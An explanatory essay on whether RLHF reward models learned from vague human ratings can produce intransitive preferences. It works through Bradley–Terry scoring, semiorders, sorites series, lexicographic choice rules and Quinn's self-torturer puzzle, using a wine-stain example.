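# Whether reward models learned from vague human ratings produce intransitive preferences

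## What is a learned preference, and what would make it intransitive?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgements of which answer is better. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, such as a rule for whether a letter of condolence is tactful. People compare answers instead, often by a standard as loose as "more helpful". A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly.

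The method makes most sense if the comparisons fit into an order. Someone who prefers answer A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Economists and philosophers call this property transitivity. Human judgements may not be transitive, and a vague standard seems like the kind of thing that would make them intransitive. If a trained system learned this intransitivity, it could in principle prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and someone could exploit that. Each step in this reasoning is open to doubt, starting with what happens to a rater's choice once training begins.

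### From a rater's choice to a trained chatbot

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "How do I get red wine out of a wool rug?" The chatbot produces two answers, a short list of steps and a longer explanation of how tannins bind to wool, and a rater marks a preference on a form. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from the AI company Anthropic's early work, with no middle. The second scale is a forced choice, so a rater who cannot decide which answer is better must still lean one way.

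Developers then usually reduce the mark to a single bit, chosen or rejected. Training can also use the strength of the preference, as Meta did when it included it as a margin for its language model Llama 2, but the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing improvements from it. So on a form without ties, a rater who finds one answer vastly better leaves the same record as a rater who has no real preference but has to pick one.

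The rater is often an AI model. In *Lecture 7*, part of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert says AI feedback "became the default" after some early debate over whether it worked. Price is one obvious reason, since he estimates that a comparison costs $1 to $10 or more per prompt from a human and less than a cent from an AI judge. He reports that academic work finds AI preference data perform about as well as human data, yet the leading laboratories still treat human data as a competitive advantage, and the mix used for the newest models is not public.

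Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not make the standard more precise. A well-known prompt for AI judges, from the chatbot evaluation MT-Bench, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, but gives no guidance on how to trade one against another. It does allow a tie. The kind of error may change, however. Lambert cites a rule of thumb that human data are noisy but not very biased, while AI data are biased but not very noisy. If the rule holds, an odd pattern in human choices may well be due to chance, whereas an odd pattern in an AI judge's choices would tend to recur.

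Developers fit a reward model to many of the raters' choices. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. The chatbot, called the policy in this setting, then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. No rater sees most of these new answers.

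### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual bridge from choices to numbers is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and ties the chance that answer A beats answer B to the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Only differences count, as Lambert points out: adding the same constant to every score leaves every prediction as it was. Fitting the model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the log loss, averaged over all the recorded pairs:

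loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected) = log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

The loss for a pair is small when the reward model scores the chosen answer much higher than the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected answer much higher. If the chosen answer scores one point higher, the loss is about 0.31; if it scores one point lower, the loss is about 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average loss.

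*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions about raters that is sufficient to derive the formula. Every answer has a fixed true value. Each rater adds a personal bias to that value, a separate one for each answer, and picks the answer with the higher total. The differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped. (A normal distribution would give a similar formula, the Thurstonian model.) Under these assumptions, all the randomness comes from which rater happens to get the pair, and each rater has a complete private ranking of the answers. This justification for the formula therefore assumes that no individual rater has intransitive preferences.

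If raters' preferences were intransitive, the training data would not readily show it. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling, where a given answer typically appears in only one comparison, with public chatbot leaderboards, where 130 language models were compared more than 1.7 million times. A circle of three answers requires each answer to appear in two comparisons, so a dataset that uses each answer only once cannot contain one. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, raters ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Pairs taken from a single ranking cannot form a circle either. The absence of circles from such data is therefore weak evidence that raters are consistent.

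Raters compare very few of the possible pairs of answers, so the reward model has to score an answer from features of its text. A learned preference in RLHF is therefore a prediction of how raters would choose between two answers, including pairs that no rater saw.

A reward model of this kind is scalar, meaning that it scores one answer at a time with a single number. A pairwise preference model takes two answers together and returns the probability that the first is better. Any three numbers can be put in order, perhaps with ties, so a ranking by scalar scores cannot be circular, even if the raters' choices are. A pairwise model's preferences can be circular. For example, it can give A a 60% chance of being better than B, B a 60% chance of being better than C, and C a 60% chance of being better than A. An AI judge that compares two answers side by side is also a pairwise model.

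### The vocabulary of preference

A rater has a strict preference when she ranks one answer above another, such as the list of steps above the lecture on tannins. She is indifferent when she treats two answers as equally good when choosing between them, as she might with two lists that differ only in punctuation.

Incompleteness is easy to mistake for indifference. A preference is incomplete when the rater neither prefers one of two answers nor is indifferent between them, for instance when a blunt answer is quick to use and a gentle one reassures a panicking host. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call these cases preferential gaps and cite empirical work that found them in people. If a rater is indifferent between two answers, correcting a typo in one should make the rater prefer it, but a rater with a preferential gap may still be unable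 to choose after a typo in the blunt answer is corrected. A single score for each answer cannot represent this gap, because two scores are either equal, which means indifference, or unequal, which means preference. A form that offers only "A", "B" and "tie" also gives the rater no way to report it.

The standard raters are asked to apply can be vague, underspecified, or both. A term is vague when it has borderline cases. If you cut an answer one word at a time, for example, there is no particular word at which it stops being "detailed". A term is underspecified when it leaves open which standard is meant, or how to weigh several standards. For advice about a rug, "more helpful" might mean quicker to follow or safer for the rug. "Shorter" is underspecified but not vague if nobody says whether to count words or characters, since neither count has borderline cases. "Helpful" is probably both.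 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that judging whether an action is helpful requires estimating the goals of the person being helped and then judging whether the action served them. With a one-line prompt, raters often have to guess those goals.

Transitivity is the condition that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A rater who ranks the steps at least as high as the lecture, and the lecture at least as high as a joke about white carpets, must rank the steps at least as high as the joke. One way to break this condition is a cycle, a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start, such as preferring the steps to the lecture, the lecture to the joke, and the joke to the steps. Another is intransitive indifference, in which a rater finds a 100-word answer as good as a 110-word answer, and the 110-word answer as good as a 120-word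 answer, yet prefers the 100-word answer to the 120-word one. A rater who simply overlooks small differences will show this pattern, which is the idea behind what theorists call a semiorder. A preferential gap, where a rater has not ranked two answers even as equals, does not by itself violate transitivity, because the condition applies only when the rater has ranked A against B and B against C.

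Ratings also vary between people and from day to day, so researchers often need a version of the condition for frequencies. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. If raters choose the steps over the lecture 70% of the time, and the lecture over the joke 60% of the time, they should choose the steps over the joke at least 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula always satisfies this because score differences add up, and in this example it predicts about 78%. An observed rate of 65% would violate strong stochastic transitivity and be evidence against the formula. It would not be a cycle, because the steps would still beat the joke most of the time.

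These conditions matter to RLHF because of a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. If preferences are complete and transitive and also satisfy continuity and independence, one utility function can represent them. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert argues that RLHF relies on this result to justify a scalar reward, but that essentially all the conditions fail in practice. Lambert's reasons are that preferences drift, depend on framing, compress many qualities into one number, and "at high complexity they can be intransitive". This last claim is Lambert's judgment rather than a measurement, and it doesn't specify how often intransitivity occurs.

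Cycles are a worry in an agent, as opposed to a questionnaire, because they can expose it to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable by the agent's own preferences but together leave it with a sure loss. For example, an agent might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and be willing to pay a cent for each improvement. If it starts with C, it can trade C for B, B for A and A for C, which leaves it with C again and three cents less.

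### Whose preferences?

Asking whether preferences are intransitive could refer to the raters, the reward model or the policy, and the answer can differ for each. The word "preference" adds to the ambiguity because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, it can mean a disposition to choose, a liking, or a judgement that takes everything into account. A human rater may have all three, while a reward model outputs scores or probabilities. For a policy, the disposition to choose is what matters when asking whether it can be exploited.

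Raters can have cyclic preferences while a scalar reward model fitted to their choices has none, because ranking responses by a single score cannot produce a cycle. A pairwise model might also acquire a cycle through fitting error, even if the raters' preferences had none. "The raters" can mean one person or a pool of people, who may each be consistent and still disagree. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) treats the reward model as a target for optimisation and not as an accurate representation of human values. On that view, there is little reason to expect the model to reproduce every quirk of its raters.

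A transitive reward does not guarantee that the policy trained on it will choose transitively. Developers train the reward model to predict choices, not to produce a good policy, as Lambert stresses in his lecture on preferences. They then train the policy by rewarding single answers, and nothing in that procedure checks whether its pairwise choices among three options would be transitive.

To test a rater for intransitivity, one has to ask about all three pairs, preferably more than once, since a single cycle may be a mistake. For a scalar reward model, it is enough to read three scores, and for a pairwise model, three probabilities. To test a policy, one has to give it a choice with something at stake and watch what it does.

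## What happens when a rater finds two answers too close to call?

Two answers about the wine stain can be so close in quality that even a careful rater cannot say which is better. Perception has a similar limit. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, for example. The nineteenth-century psychophysicist Gustav Fechner explained such failures with a threshold called the just noticeable difference, which is the smallest increase in a stimulus that a person recognises as an increase.

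Theories of preference generally ignored this limit and assumed that indifference is transitive. The economist Armstrong objected in 1939, and Luce's *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956) developed a theory without the assumption. Suzuki's *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (2010) quotes Luce's example of a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Someone prepares 401 cups, the first with one cube's weight of sugar and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more, so that the last contains five. The person is indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, he would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but he prefers the first.

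### Three answers and a threshold

In the simplest form of Luce's semiorder, every option x has a score u(x), and a person prefers x to y only if the difference exceeds a fixed threshold δ:

u(x) > u(y) + δ

If neither option beats the other by that much, the person is indifferent.

Suppose three answers to the rug question have quality 0, 1 and 2, and a rater notices a difference only when it exceeds 1.5. The worst and middle answers differ by 1, as do the middle and best, so she is indifferent between the answers in each pair. But the worst and best differ by 2, so she prefers the best, which makes her indifference intransitive.

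A rater who finds some answers too close to call still has transitive strict preferences. Suppose she prefers one answer to another exactly when it scores more than 1.5 higher. If she prefers A to B and B to C, then A scores more than 3 above C, so she also prefers A to C and her strict preferences can't form a cycle. Luce's theory also lets the threshold vary with quality, so a rater might notice a small improvement in a poor answer but miss the same improvement in an excellent one. Cycles are still impossible because the preferred answer always has the higher score.

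A threshold makes the typo test unreliable for telling indifference from a preferential gap. Correcting a typo might raise the middle answer from 1 to 1.01, and the rater would still not prefer it to the worst answer, even though she has no gap. Larger improvements make a better test. A rater might see three versions of the blunt answer, each noticeably better than the last, and be unable to rank a gentle answer against any of them. No fixed threshold can produce this pattern, because the best blunt version would be more than two thresholds above the worst, so the gentle answer could not be within one threshold of both. Something other than coarse perception must explain the pattern, probably a preferential gap.

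### The sorites series for "helpful"

Luce's coffee cup example resembles an ancient puzzle, the sorites paradox. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap leaves a heap. If both claims are true, removing grains one at a time eventually leaves a single grain that is still a heap.

"Helpful" allows the same kind of series. Suppose we start with a clear 100-word set of instructions for the rug and add one filler word at a time until the answer runs to 5,000 words. No single word changes the helpfulness enough for anyone to care, but almost any rater would prefer the original to the final version, where the user has to find the instructions among 4,900 words of padding. If each answer is as helpful as its neighbour, and "as helpful as" is transitive, the padded answer is as helpful as the original. A semiorder avoids this conclusion because it allows each answer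 to be as helpful as its neighbour without requiring "as helpful as" to be transitive.

Unlike a single grain of sugar, which a drinker cannot taste, an extra filler word is visible to the rater. She is indifferent to it because it is too small to matter, so a word counter on her screen would not remove the problem.

A fixed threshold is still an artificial way to describe the rater. If each filler word lowers quality by 0.001 and the threshold is 1.5, she overlooks 1,500 extra words and objects to 1,501. A more realistic rater would object at different points on different days. Suzuki points out that Fechner's notion of a threshold was statistical, whereas Luce wanted a non-statistical counterpart.

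### Halpern's reply

This variation is central to Halpern's explanation in *Intransitivity and Vagueness* (2018), which argues that people's reports can be intransitive even when their perceptions are not.

He imagines a robot that tastes coffee with a crude sensor. Any cup with 0 to 9 grains of sugar gives a reading of 0, a cup with 10 to 19 grains gives a reading of 1, and so on. If the robot only compared readings, indistinguishability would be transitive, because two cups would be indistinguishable exactly when their readings matched. But the robot would then always distinguish 9 grains from 10, which a person tasting the coffee would not.

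Halpern therefore makes the sensor slightly unreliable, with an error of up to about four grains, so a cup with 8 grains may read 0 one time and 1 the next. Since two identical cups can give readings one apart, it makes sense for the robot to report a difference only when the readings are at least two apart. Cups with 5, 15 and 25 grains read 0, 1 and 2, so the robot reports that the 15-grain cup is as sweet as each of the other two, but that the 25-grain cup is sweeter than the 5-grain cup. These reports follow the same pattern as the rater's judgements of the three answers, even though they are based on ordinary numbers in their usual order.

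On this view, perceived sweetness is a relation between tastings rather than cups. A tasting is a cup together with the taster's state, including the time and what she has drunk recently. The equivalent for a rater is one reading of one answer, together with her mood and the other answers she has read beforehand. Her impressions from those readings may be consistently ordered even though she can report that A ties with B and B ties with C, but not that A ties with C.

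Halpern also explains why the sorites argument is so tempting. When people consider whether one grain matters, they imagine being asked about a heap for the first time, and someone who has just called something a heap would probably still call it one after a grain is removed. Someone who has already answered thousands of such questions is in a different state, and at some point she will change her answer. Most raters never get that far, because they see only one pair from a possible series and reasonably judge that the edit makes no difference.

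This makes the rater look more coherent, but it is of limited help to a reward model, which has no description of her state of mind and must predict her reports about answers. Halpern accepts that these reports can be intransitive. The transitive perceptions he proposes are also hard to test. If a taster's state includes the time, no tasting can happen twice, so an experimenter cannot repeat a suspicious comparison to check whether it was intransitive. Halpern gives a consistent model of how perception might work, but no experiments showing that it does.

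Letting raters declare a tie would not remove the vagueness. Halpern considers allowing the answer "I'm not prepared to say" and notes that there would be no clear point at which a person starts to use it.

### When the form has no tie

A forced-choice form does not let the rater say that two answers are too close to call. *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices* (Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker, 1995) describes such forms as common in practical uses of paired comparison. Three answers make three pairs, which gives eight possible sets of choices. In six of these, one answer wins twice, another wins once and the last never wins, which gives a ranking. In the other two, each answer wins once, because the rater picks A over B, B over C and C over A, or the opposite in every pair.

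Suppose the rater cannot tell any of the three answers apart and flips a coin for each pair. All eight sets of choices are equally likely and two of them are cycles, so she produces a cycle 25% of the time even though she has no preference among the answers.

The rater with answers of quality 0, 1 and 2 does no better. She always picks the best over the worst and flips a coin for the other two pairs. If she happens to pick the worst over the middle and the middle over the best, the form records a cycle, and the chance of that is 1/2 × 1/2 = 25%. One firm preference does not lower the rate. A rater with a threshold needs two firm preferences to rule out a cycle:

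| How the three answers look to the rater | Pairs she settles by coin flip | Chance of a recorded cycle |
|---|---|---|
| All three are too close to call | 3 | 25% |
| Only the best and worst are clearly different | 2 | 25% |
| Two are too close; the third is clearly better or worse than both | 1 | 0% |
| All three are clearly different | 0 | 0% |

Often a rater leans towards one answer without choosing it every time. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, give the chance of a cycle for any three win rates, provided the choices are independent:

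P(cycle) = P(A beats B) × P(B beats C) × P(C beats A) + P(A beats C) × P(C beats B) × P(B beats A)

Suppose raters prefer answer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and A to C 70% of the time. If each pair is judged once, independently, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.108. The chance of the reverse cycle is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.112, so the total chance of a cycle is 22%. These win rates are almost exactly what the Bradley–Terry formula predicts for three answers with evenly spaced scores (it gives 69% for A over C). Raters can therefore follow the formula, with a fixed quality for every answer, and still produce a cycle in more than a fifth of such triples. Cycles are rarer when the answers are further apart in quality. If A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time each, the formula predicts that A beats C about 99% of the time, and the chance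 of a cycle drops to 2%.

A vague standard and a form that doesn't allow ties are enough to produce a cycle, so a recorded cycle is poor evidence of a cyclic preference. Researchers can use a standard test, published by Kendall and Babington Smith in 1940, to compare the number of cycles with the number expected from guessing. Statistical software from the University of Tübingen reports the expected count for random choices. Ten answers form 120 triples, so a rater who guesses throughout should produce about 30 cycles. A much lower count is good evidence that she was not guessing throughout, but it does not show what caused the remaining cycles. Singh and Davidov (2026) have developed tests with substantially more power to detect cyclical preferences than the Kendall–Smith test.

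Asking the rater again is more informative. Maas and colleagues, who developed their method for choosing between treatments for cancer of the larynx, present each pair an odd number of times, commonly three or five. They assume that true preferences contain no cycles and that observed cycles come from errors, so they let more consistent choices overrule less consistent ones. They treat a cycle as possibly genuine only when it is formed by choices that never varied. If a rater compares three answers in pairs, sees each pair three times and chooses at random, the chance that all nine choices fit a single cycle is 1 in 256. Taking the majority choice for each pair is much less effective, because the majority of three random choices is still a 50/50 choice, and 25% of triples would still look cyclic.

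A rater's majority choices can form a cycle even over hundreds of repetitions if her impressions of some answers fluctuate more than her impressions of others. In an example from Rubinstein and Segal, a rater values A at 4 a third of the time and at 1 otherwise, B at 3 two-thirds of the time and at 0 otherwise, and C always at 2. All three average 2. If she forms a fresh impression of both answers for every comparison and picks the higher, she will choose A over B 56% of the time, B over C 67% of the time, and C over A 67% of the time. More repetitions would make the majorities more likely to show this cycle. A single round of three comparisons produces a cycle 8 times in 27, about 30%, which Rubinstein and Segal prove is the maximum for this procedure.

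All these rates assume that the rater judges each answer afresh in every comparison, but real raters may remember what they have just read. Rubinstein and Segal also consider a person who carries her impression of an answer from one comparison into the next. For three answers whose impressions vary in the same way, this cuts the chance of a cycle from 1 in 4 to 1 in 12. A fixed habit for breaking ties can remove cycles entirely. For example, a rater who finds all three answers equally good and always picks the longer one is ranking them by length. But if she can tell the best from the worst and uses length only for the pairs that are too close to call, the same habit can produce the same cycle every time she compares them.

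## Can vagueness turn indifference into a cycle of strict preferences?

A rater who overlooks small differences in quality still has transitive strict preferences if she judges only by quality. Her preferences can form a cycle if she uses a second criterion when two answers seem equally good, like the rater who picked the longer of two similar answers. This can happen even if she never guesses or makes a mistake.

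### A rule that produces a cycle

Suppose a rater scores three answers to the rug question on clarity and completeness:

| Answer | Clarity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 3 |

Clarity matters more to her than completeness, but "clearer" is vague. When two answers differ in clarity by one point or less, she ignores the gap and picks the more complete one. A and B differ by one point, so she picks B, which is more complete. B and C also differ by one point, so she picks C for the same reason. A and C differ by two points, so she picks A, which is clearer. She therefore prefers C to B, B to A, and A to C.

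Theorists call this rule a lexicographic semiorder. "Lexicographic" refers to dictionaries, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters match, and "semiorder" refers to the threshold a difference must pass to count as clear.

The cycle contains no noise, so the rater will make the same choices if she sees the same pairs next week. The cycle would therefore still appear under the repeated presentations that Maas and colleagues used.

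The rater's strict preferences form a cycle because she ignores small gaps in clarity but not in completeness, and because the more complete answers here are less clear. If she looked only at clarity, or if she also ignored one-point gaps in completeness, she would have intransitive indifference but no cycle.

A rater who added up points could not get a cycle from these answers. If she counted clarity double, A would score 7, B 6 and C 5. If she counted it half, the order would reverse. With any fixed weight, each answer has a total, so the answers can be ranked. The lexicographic rater has no fixed weight, since she ignores clarity when she compares A with B but goes by clarity alone when she compares A with C.

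Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, describe a more general procedure, which they take from the economist Ariel Rubinstein. The chooser first checks whether one option is better on both attributes. If neither is, she looks for an attribute on which the two options are similar, ignores it, and chooses by the other. If that fails, she uses some further criterion. With two attributes, this procedure can give a transitive order only under very restrictive conditions. They report that Xavier Vilà proved in 1998 that it will generate intransitivities with three or more attributes.

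### The self-torturer

The best-known case with this structure is a thought experiment that the philosopher Warren Quinn published in 1990. In Voorhoeve and Binmore's retelling, Alice wears a portable machine that passes a continuous electric current through her body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0, where she feels nothing, to 1,000. She first experiments with the dial for as long as she likes and finds that she can tell distant settings apart but feels no difference between neighbouring ones.

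Alice is then offered $10,000 each week to advance the dial by one setting, but she can never turn it back. Each week the offer looks good, because she gains $10,000 and feels no worse. At setting 1,000 she has $10 million and is in such pain that she would give back all the money to return to 0. She therefore prefers each setting to the one before it, but also prefers 0 to 1,000. Money works like completeness in the rater's rule, and pain works like clarity, since she ignores small changes in it but large ones override everything else.

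Quinn held that intransitivity alone is not grounds for dismissing these preferences as irrational. Each rests on an ordinary reason. Most people would take $10,000 for a change they cannot feel, and most would refuse a lifetime of agony for any amount of money. He also thought the pattern was common. Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, lists some of Quinn's examples, including one more bite of food, one more puff of a cigarette and one more moment of idleness.

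So Quinn kept the preferences and changed the theory of choice. On his theory, Alice should pick a stopping point in advance and stick to it, even if she would rather go on when she gets there. As Asgeirsson notes, Quinn still took "better than" to be transitive, so on his view it can be rational to have cyclic preferences even though "better than" does not cycle. Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, doubts that he can hold both views. If "better" means "serves Alice's preferences better", it should cycle when her preferences do. If it means something else, it is unclear why it matters to a theory about serving one's own preferences.

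### Can every step be imperceptible?

Alice's report that no two neighbouring settings feel different is harder to interpret than it looks. Voorhoeve and Binmore imagine that she visits each setting many times and writes down how it feels each time. At setting 10 she might write "no discomfort" 82% of the time and "slight discomfort" 18% of the time, and at setting 11 the figures might be 81% and 19%. If two settings feel the same only when these records match exactly, some neighbours must feel different, because otherwise the record for setting 1,000 would match the record for setting 0.

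They allow that two settings can still be "indistinguishable in isolation". Suppose Alice reports "very great pain" 49% of the time when she jumps from setting 0 to setting 750, and 51% of the time when she jumps from 0 to 751. But when she moves back and forth between 750 and 751, she reports it exactly half the time at each. If she only compares these two settings with each other, she will never find the difference.

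This argument doesn't resolve the puzzle, because the puzzle doesn't depend on imperceptible steps. Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, raise the payment to $100,000 and point out that accepting it for a slight but noticeable increase in pain seems just as reasonable. The rater's cycle doesn't depend on imperceptible differences either, since she may see that A is a little clearer than B and decide that the difference is too small to matter.

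### A shortcut or a considered preference?

Voorhoeve and Binmore think that Alice, in this version of the case, is using Rubinstein's procedure as a shortcut, which is often sensible. She compares pain with pain and money with money, so she never has to work out how much pain $10,000 is worth. But over a thousand steps, the shortcut leads her to disregard a small difference in pain each time, and these differences add up to an enormous one.

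Voorhoeve and Binmore propose comparing every setting with the same baseline. Alice asks herself how much money would make staying at setting 0 as good as moving to each of the others. She might need $60,000 to give up a move to setting 11, and she might pay up to $50,000 to avoid setting 749. Setting 11 would then rank above setting 749. Because every setting gets a number, this ranking cannot contain a cycle, and it will disagree with some of her earlier choices. They conclude that those choices were mistaken.

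Tenenbaum and Raffman find this implausible. People who give cyclic answers in experiments tend to recognise a mistake when they see the cycle, whereas readers of Quinn's story still want to take the money at every step and don't know which preference to give up. Tenenbaum and Raffman also argue that a shortcut can go wrong only if it is meant to find something. Alice's preferences settle the exchange rate between money and pain for her, so she isn't trying to discover the right one.

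This second objection defends Alice well, but not the rater, who is supposed to estimate how well an answer would serve a person with a wine stain on the rug. When the rater picks B over A and then C over B, she ignores two losses of clarity that she herself considers decisive when she sees them together. Voorhoeve and Binmore's diagnosis is therefore more convincing for raters than for the case they wrote it for.

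### Living with the cycle

Some philosophers see nothing to correct. MacIntosh (2010), in *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination*, argues that it is not irrational to have intransitive preferences or to choose from them. At each setting, Alice would be worse off by her own pairwise preferences if she stayed where she was, so moving on does not make her worse off than before. (MacIntosh doubts that Quinn's case is coherent, though. He thinks it makes sense only if Alice's preferences are transitive after all and nothing about them is vague.)

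Tenenbaum and Raffman grant that intransitive preferences may be rational, but they deny that Alice has only pairwise preferences. If she could choose one setting from all 1,001, she would never choose the last, but her pairwise preferences lead her to it.

Tenenbaum and Raffman trace the problem to what they call vague projects, goals that have no definite point of completion. Someone who is writing a book can always read one more newspaper article and still finish the book, but if she always chooses the article, she will never finish. The pattern is irrational even though no single choice to read is. Alice has two such projects, making enough money and living a life relatively free of pain. Together these require her to stop somewhere in an acceptable range, but there is no best place to stop and she doesn't need a plan. If she meant to stop at setting 25 and stops at 26, with more money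 and tolerable pain, they see no failure of rationality, whereas on Quinn's account she has broken her commitment.

This solution tells Alice how to act without making her pairwise preferences transitive. Tenenbaum and Raffman think making them transitive would be a mistake. They imagine Barry, who has mild chronic back pain and is offered $100,000 for a single injection that will worsen it by an amount he can't notice. Surely he may accept. But if preferences over the whole series were transitive, there would have to be some level of pain at which a person like Barry should refuse the offer, even if no further injections were available.

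### Is the self-torturer only a sorites?

In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (2016), Elson accepts that there is such a level. He argues that the puzzle is a version of the heap paradox, so "one more step is always worth it" is false in the same way as "one grain never makes the difference". The first claim seems true only because no particular step looks like the exception.

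Elson starts from a precise model in which each payment is worth 5 units to Alice, while her total discomfort grows by about a third with every setting. The tenth step adds about 4.3 units of discomfort and the eleventh about 5.8, so she should stop at setting 10, where her net benefit peaks. He then makes the model vague, so that nobody can say where the peak lies. Some step near it is still the first that isn't worth taking, so Alice does not really prefer each setting to the one before, and the cycle disappears.

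Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that the puzzle is a sorites, because at each step Alice judges whether a particular increase in pain is worth the money, rather than looking for the line between bearable and unbearable pain. Elson replies that this comparison can also have a vague boundary, since the steps range from clearly worth taking to clearly not worth taking.

Asgeirsson disagrees with Elson. In the heap paradox, once it is doubtful whether the piles are heaps, the only reason to call the next one a heap is that the last one was, but in Quinn's case there is a separate reason for each step. If Alice found herself at setting 999 with no memory of how she got there, she would still gain $10,000 by moving to 1,000 and would feel no difference. Elson has to say that she should refuse. Asgeirsson adds that a logic in which a chain of valid inferences can be invalid blocks the heap paradox, but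 would not remove the separate reason for each step in Quinn's case.

The dispute depends largely on whether the steps are imperceptible. Elson admits that his model doesn't solve the case where they are, and says that this case is a problem for every view. But the records of Alice's discomfort show that not all the steps can be imperceptible. Once a step hurts even slightly, $10,000 is no longer obviously worth it to a person already in agony, and a hidden peak becomes believable.

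The charge applies less to the three answers about the rug, because the rater makes three separate choices. She does not reason along a series or use a principle about small differences to go past the point where she would otherwise stop. Elson's argument might show that one of her choices is wrong about which answer is better, but it could not show that she didn't make that choice.

### What theories of vagueness imply

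Elson divides theories of vagueness into two kinds. On epistemic theories, a vague term has a sharp boundary that nobody knows. On indeterminist theories, the boundary is unsettled, perhaps because people's use of the word has never fixed one. On supervaluationism, a well-known indeterminist theory, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the term precise.

Suppose "more helpful" means having a higher total for clarity and completeness, and clarity counts for "about as much" as completeness. "About" is vague, so suppose any weight for clarity from half to double that of completeness is acceptable. In the totals above, A comes first and C last if clarity counts double, C comes first and A last if it counts half, and all three tie if the weights are equal.

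An epistemicist would say that one weight is correct and the answers have one true ranking, though nobody knows which. A supervaluationist would say that neither "A is more helpful than B" nor its opposite is true, but that "these answers have a transitive ranking" is true because it holds for every acceptable weight. On both theories, a rater who chooses in a cycle has made a mistake. She was wrong to pick B over A and C over B if clarity counts double, and wrong to pick A over C if it counts half.

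The argument depends on what is vague. Suppose instead that "more helpful" works like the rater's own rule, and that the vague part is how large a gap in clarity has to be before it decides:

| Clarity decides if the gap is more than | Resulting preferences |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | A over B, B over C, A over C |
| 1.5 points | C over B, B over A, A over C |
| 2.5 points | C over B, B over A, C over A |

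Any threshold of at least 1 but less than 2 produces the cycle. If all the acceptable thresholds lie in that range, a supervaluationist must accept that the cycle is real, and so must an epistemicist, whichever threshold is the true one. Theories of vagueness therefore protect transitivity only if the vague relation would be an ordering once made precise. They cannot establish that "more helpful" is such a relation.

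### Keeping "better than" transitive

The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have argued that even "better than" may fail to be transitive. Their examples start with a period of excruciating torture and end with many years of a mosquito bite. Each pain in the sequence is slightly milder and much longer than the one before. At every step the shorter pain seems better than the longer one, but the mosquito bite seems better than the torture.

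Qizilbash (2005), in *Transitivity and vagueness*, uses vagueness to keep the "better than" relation transitive. Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, illustrates the idea with the word "awful". A much longer pain is worse than a slightly more intense one as long as both are awful or neither is. This need not hold when only one of them is awful, and because the line between awful and non-awful pains is vague, nobody can point to the pair where it fails. "Clear enough to follow" might divide a series of answers in a similar way. Handfield doubts the vagueness explanation because two pains can both be borderline cases of "awful" while one is definitely worse than the other.

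Handfield's own proposal is that some pairs in the series are incomparable, so a person comparing them has a preferential gap. He imagines someone who can't decide between years of bad flu and a longer stretch of migraine, and who won't swap whichever he has for the other, even with a small bonus. Breaking a cycle takes more than one such gap. If the rater really prefers A to C and C to B, transitivity commits her to preferring A to B, so that pair can't be the only gap. The most natural revision is to keep A over C and treat the other two pairs as gaps.

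Handfield's example uses an imaginary subject, but an experimenter could test the proposal's prediction by giving the rater one of the two answers and letting her exchange it for the other. If she follows the lexicographic rule, she will end up with B rather than A, whichever she starts with. If her preferences have a gap, she will tend to keep the answer she has, even if the other answer is slightly improved.

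### A rater who sees one pair at a time

Unlike Alice, a rater usually doesn't know she is in a series. She may compare A with B on Monday and B with C on Thursday, with dozens of other questions in between. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a self-torturer in the same position, who forgets each earlier step and has no reason to expect another. They say he seems rational in accepting every payment, even though he ends up in agony. The rater can likewise defend each of her choices. MacIntosh's view also suits the rater better than it suits Alice, because nobody has asked the rater to choose from the whole set.

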